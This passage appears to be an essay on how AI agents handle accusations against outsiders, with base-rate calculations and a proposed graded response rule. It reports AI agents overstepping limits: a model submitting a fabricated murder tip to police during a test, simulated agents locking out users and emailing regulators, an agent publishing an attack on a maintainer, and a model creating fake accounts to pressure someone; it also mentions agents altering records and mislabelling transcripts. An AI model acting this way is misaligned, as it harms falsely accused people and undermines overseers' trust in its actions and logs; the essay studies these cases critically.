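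Even passing on an accusation can harm the person accused. *APPA* (2026), a paper on controlling what information agents leak, includes a test in which an agent handles a whistleblower's complaint. The agent has to send a supervisor a summary of the allegations, keep the complainant anonymous, and send the complainant a reference number. This is a sensible test of whether an agent protects its source. But the instructions don't tell the agent to mark the allegations as unverified, or to make sure that the supervisor isn't the person accused. A company that used the same instructions for real complaints would protect the complainant but leave the accused without either safeguard.

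### What one accusation is worth

Say that one person in 1,000 has committed the kind of fraud in question, and that people accuse 80% of the culprits and 0.5% of the innocent. Among 100,000 people there are 100 culprits, of whom 80 face an accusation, and 99,900 innocent people, of whom about 500 do. So

P(guilty | accused) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 14%

The accusation has made guilt about 138 times as likely as before, so an agent should not ignore it, but the accused person is still probably innocent.

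The 0.5% rate of false accusations depends on what accusers expect to happen, so agents that act too readily on accusations can make them much less informative. If one email is enough to make agents drop a tuner, rival tuners and bitter former business partners have a reason to write one. Suppose the share of innocent people falsely accused rises to 2%. About 2,000 innocent people are then accused along with the same 80 culprits, and the probability that an accused person is guilty falls to about 4%.

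True accusations might become more common too, because victims have more reason to write if somebody will act. In this example they can't rise by much, since people already accuse 80% of the culprits. Even if people accused 95% of them, the probability of guilt would be only 4.5%. But many kinds of wrongdoing go mostly unreported. If people had accused only 5% of culprits before, and agents' readiness to act raised that to 40%, the probability of guilt would rise from 1% to 2%, even with the same rise in false accusations. Whether agents' readiness to act makes accusations more or less reliable depends on which kind grows by the larger factor, and nobody seems to have measured this for AI agents.

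The agent can improve its estimate with little effort by asking the accuser for a checkable detail, such as the name of the van's real owner. Suppose 70% of truthful accusers and 10% of false accusers can give a detail that holds up. If this accuser gives one, the probability that the accusation is true rises from 14% to 53%. If not, it falls to 5%.

A second accusation adds a lot of evidence if it is independent of the first. With the original rates, two independent accusers would bring the probability of guilt to 96%. But a second email adds nothing if its writer only heard the story from the first accuser, as with copied markers in a shared blacklist. Independence is harder to judge than it used to be, since one person with a language model can write twenty emails in twenty styles.

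Under the rule used earlier for timing, a 14% chance of guilt justifies a measure only if a guilty person left alone would do more than about six times as much harm as the measure would do to an innocent person. At 4%, the factor is 25. The rule may allow the agent to ask Owen a question before his next booking, but it doesn't allow the agent to warn every venue in the county.

### When the agent makes the accusation

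On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

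Claude's false tip did little damage. Police later found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip also named no suspect, but if the page had mentioned a neighbour or a former boyfriend, the model might just as easily have falsely accused a real person.

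Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That seems plausible, and it makes the case more worrying for anyone who might be accused. Most of the debate about agents and the police concerns models that report people because they seem to have done wrong, but no suspicion prompted this tip. A developer could train a model never to act as an informer and still get the same result, because the task was to fill in a form. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A plain ban on sending anything to the police would probably have worked better than an instruction to avoid harm.

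Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police. An innocent suspect could have been under investigation that whole time. Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), grouping it with other sensitive forms that Claude shouldn't have submitted on real websites. Stan (2026) adds in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which officials processed. There is no way to tell how common such submissions are, because Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

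Models have also reported people for apparent wrongdoing, though mostly in simulations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 made this widely known. Researchers gave Opus 4 access to a command line, showed it what looked like serious wrongdoing by its users and told it something like "act boldly". It often locked the users out of their systems, or emailed journalists and the authorities. In one simulation it worked for a drug company, found apparently falsified trial data and wrote to the US drug regulator.

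Some software developers were furious. One, quoted by VentureBeat, wrote, "i will never give this model access to my computer." A calmer essay published by O'Reilly praised Anthropic for disclosing the behaviour, which its author didn't believe anyone had seen outside research.

Later work suggests that whether an agent reports misconduct depends heavily on the setting. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged various kinds of misconduct and found that reporting rates differed widely between model families. A prompt that urged the agent to act morally raised the rates substantially. More tools and a detailed workflow lowered them, presumably because they gave the agent other ways to act on what it had found. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) describes a benchmark, WhistleBench, that also counts writing an unauthorised file as a form of reporting.

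In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib, turned down code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He could do so much more easily than most people because he has a blog and the discussion of the code was public. If an agent posted that Owen sells stolen vans, Owen might only find out when customers stopped calling.

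### The argument for restraint

These cases suggest an argument that an agent should do very little about an accusation on its own authority:

1. The agent usually can't verify the accusation.
2. Someone may have planted the evidence in order to make the agent act.
3. Many copies of the same model are at work, so one error of judgment repeats across all of them.
4. The accused person is absent and has no way to answer.
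5. Acting on a false accusation harms an innocent person, sometimes permanently.
6. So the agent shouldn't take steps against the accused because of the accusation alone.

The first premise is true of a chatbot without tools, but less true of the hall's agent, which can ask the accuser for details and Owen for the purchase papers. Still, the agent can't visit Owen or phone a colleague who has known him for years, and the papers could be forged. A human booking manager has some of the same limits, so this premise is more a reason to check first than a reason to treat agents differently.

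The second premise is stronger, and the whistleblowing experiments support it. Researchers invented the drug company and its trial and wrote the incriminating files, and the model sent an accusation to a regulator because of them. The experiments therefore also show that planted evidence can lead a model to accuse whoever the files blame. Anthropic gave a similar warning at the time, quoted by BGR, about users who give an agent incomplete or misleading information.

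Corroboration can also be faked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to the institute's own report, the model made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Several fake accounts with the same complaint could look to the maintainer like several witnesses. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also describes simulated agents that altered records and mislabelled a transcript, so an agent's own logs aren't proof either.

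People also fall for forged evidence, so the important difference is how the errors add up, which is the third premise. Suppose 10,000 venues receive the same false email about Owen. If each has a human manager with a 5% chance of believing it, and they judge independently, about 500 venues drop him. If all the venues use the same model, the accuser can first test different emails on a private copy. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of working, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of finding one that does. That email could then work at nearly all 10,000 venues. Using models from several companies would help less than one might hope, because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that different companies' models share many of their errors.

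Shared weights also have an advantage, because a developer that learns about the trick can fix every copy, whereas 10,000 managers would each need to hear about it. But the developer has to learn about it first, and Owen is the person most likely to notice it.

That is why the fourth premise matters so much. Anthropic would have found a false tip about a named man much sooner if he had been able to complain. But the premise describes how people build agents now, and they could build them differently. The hall could publish an address for disputes, and its agent could write to Owen. The argument for restraint would then be weaker, because the agent would have heard both sides before acting.

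The conclusion is only that the agent should not punish Owen because of the email. It isn't a reason to delete the email or withhold it from the manager.

### What restraint costs victims

If the email is true and the hall's agent files it away, the hall keeps hiring a thief and giving him keys to the building. If the accusation is more serious, someone could die because the agent waited. When an agent that arranges babysitters reads "he hit my daughter last week," the lack of proof doesn't make it reasonable to send the same man to another family that evening.

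People often act on hearsay, and in many cases they should. A nursery manager who heard that an employee might be a danger to children would keep him away from them until someone had looked into it. In many places the law requires teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse without waiting for proof. An AI agent that demanded proof before acting would be applying a stricter standard than a good professional does.

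Companies have learned that failing to report a user can be a serious mistake. OpenAI did not tell the police when it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and its chief executive apologised to the town in April 2026. Anthropic has since reported at least two of its own users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases. On a Friday in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man said he had been joking, and by early September nobody had arrested or charged him.

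The second user was a woman in Florida who told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. According to her arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff read them and Anthropic reported her. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed the case, and that AI companies face lawsuits for doing too much about threats as well as for doing too little.

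In both cases the company had the users' own words rather than a third party's accusation. The cases still show that a company can respond to possible danger without letting the model contact the police. In the Florida case, a person read the messages before anyone called the sheriff, and the officers could investigate further.

That is also the best reply to the nursery manager. She keeps the man away from children for a few days and tells someone who can investigate. She doesn't post his name online, and he can find out who sent him home and complain about her. The hearsay justifies a temporary restriction and a referral, and an AI agent could take both steps.

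Referral isn't expensive either. The original example has about 580 accusations, 80 of them true. If human review costs £20 per accusation, that comes to about £145 for each culprit accused, or about £520 if false accusations rise to 2%. Even the higher figure seems affordable for violence or serious fraud, though perhaps not for a complaint that a tuner arrived late.

### What developers tell their models

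Developers mostly forbid their models to report anyone on their own initiative. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right once other options have run out. But it tells Claude to basically rule this out for now, because the model's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It also says that this can mean falling short of what an exemplary human professional would do.

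Under the constitution, Claude can still raise a concern with the people it works for, decline to continue, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has set up for that kind of concern. It should treat instructions in an email or a document as information, not as orders, so the hall's agent doesn't have to obey "Don't hire Owen Tranter." Claude should still care about the interests of people who aren't its users or operators.

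OpenAI's Model Spec similarly says that a model shouldn't take it upon itself to enforce laws or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. By default, the spec also gives no authority to instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool outputs.

These rules seem right for agents making accusations, because so little is known about how often models would be wrong. They give much less guidance on the other two roles. Neither document sets out what an agent should do when it receives an accusation about an outsider, including whether to tell that person and how to correct a warning it has already passed on. An agent could follow both documents and still quietly stop booking Owen, because that isn't whistleblowing.

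The rules for the companies' own staff are even vaguer. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies specify what the company may report, but not who decides, how quickly they must decide or what threshold they apply. Publishing an exact threshold might help people who plan violence stay below it, but the company could still publish who reviews such cases, how many it refers to the police and how many of those referrals turn out to be mistaken.

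### A graded rule

An agent needs something between ignoring the email and cutting Owen off. The rule below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it. It has six steps:

1. **Record the source.** Note who made the accusation, when, and whether they saw the events themselves. Keep those details attached whenever the accusation moves.
2. **Ask.** Request something checkable from the accuser.
3. **Hold.** If waiting is dangerous, pause only what the agent can restart, and set an end date.
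4. **Refer.** Give the matter to a person with the authority to decide.
5. **Tell the accused where it is safe**, with enough detail for an answer.
6. **Correct.** If the accusation fails, tell everyone who received it.

How far the agent goes depends on how much harm is at stake and how well supported the accusation is:

| What supports the accusation | Minor (arrives late) | Serious (sells stolen goods) | Danger to someone's safety |
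|---|---|---|---|
| One person's word | Record it | Ask, then refer | Hold and refer at once |
| A detail that checks out, or an independent second source | Mention it to the manager | Hold new bookings for two days, refer, and tell the accused | Hold, refer, and use any emergency channel the operator has set up |
| A finding by a body that heard the accused | Apply the operator's policy | Refer for a decision | Hold and refer at once |

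In every box of the table, the agent acting alone may take only steps that can be reversed. It may not permanently cancel a contract, publish a name or write to the police. When the matter is serious, the agent refers even a finding to a person, partly because the finding may be about a different O. Tranter.

In Owen's case, the agent asks the sender whose van it was and how they know. It keeps his existing bookings in place and tells the manager: "An email from an address we don't know claims that Owen Tranter sold a van he didn't own. I haven't confirmed this." If the sender replies with a name and a plausible document, the agent stops offering Owen new work for two days and asks him about the van. When he sends the purchase papers, the manager lifts the hold.

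Telling someone they have been accused can be dangerous. If a tenant writes to a housing association's agent that her partner beats her, asking the partner for his side could get her killed. A trained person should decide what to tell him and when. A trained person should also make that decision in a fraud investigation where the suspect could destroy evidence. In the concert hall case, the risk is small, and the manager can usually leave out the accuser's name.

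Parts of this rule build on existing practice. Developers already tell their models to take concerns to the people they work for, and not to contact outsiders without authority. The findings of Agrawal and colleagues give some reason to think that agents with a clear workflow will keep to it more often. The time limits, the duty to tell the accused and the combinations in the table are proposals. An operator could test them by sending its agent both true and false accusations and counting how many innocent people it puts on hold, for how long, and how many real warnings it fails to refer.

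The duty to correct has at least a partial precedent. Stan reports that after the Philadelphia disclosure, US officials said AI companies must notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. A similar duty for accusations would have to cover the agent's memory as well as its emails. If the agent saved a note that Owen is a fraud risk, it may keep ranking him below other tuners long after the manager has cleared him, and neither Owen nor the manager would know why. The agent should attach the correction to the original note rather than delete the note, so that it can recognize the same story if another email repeats it.
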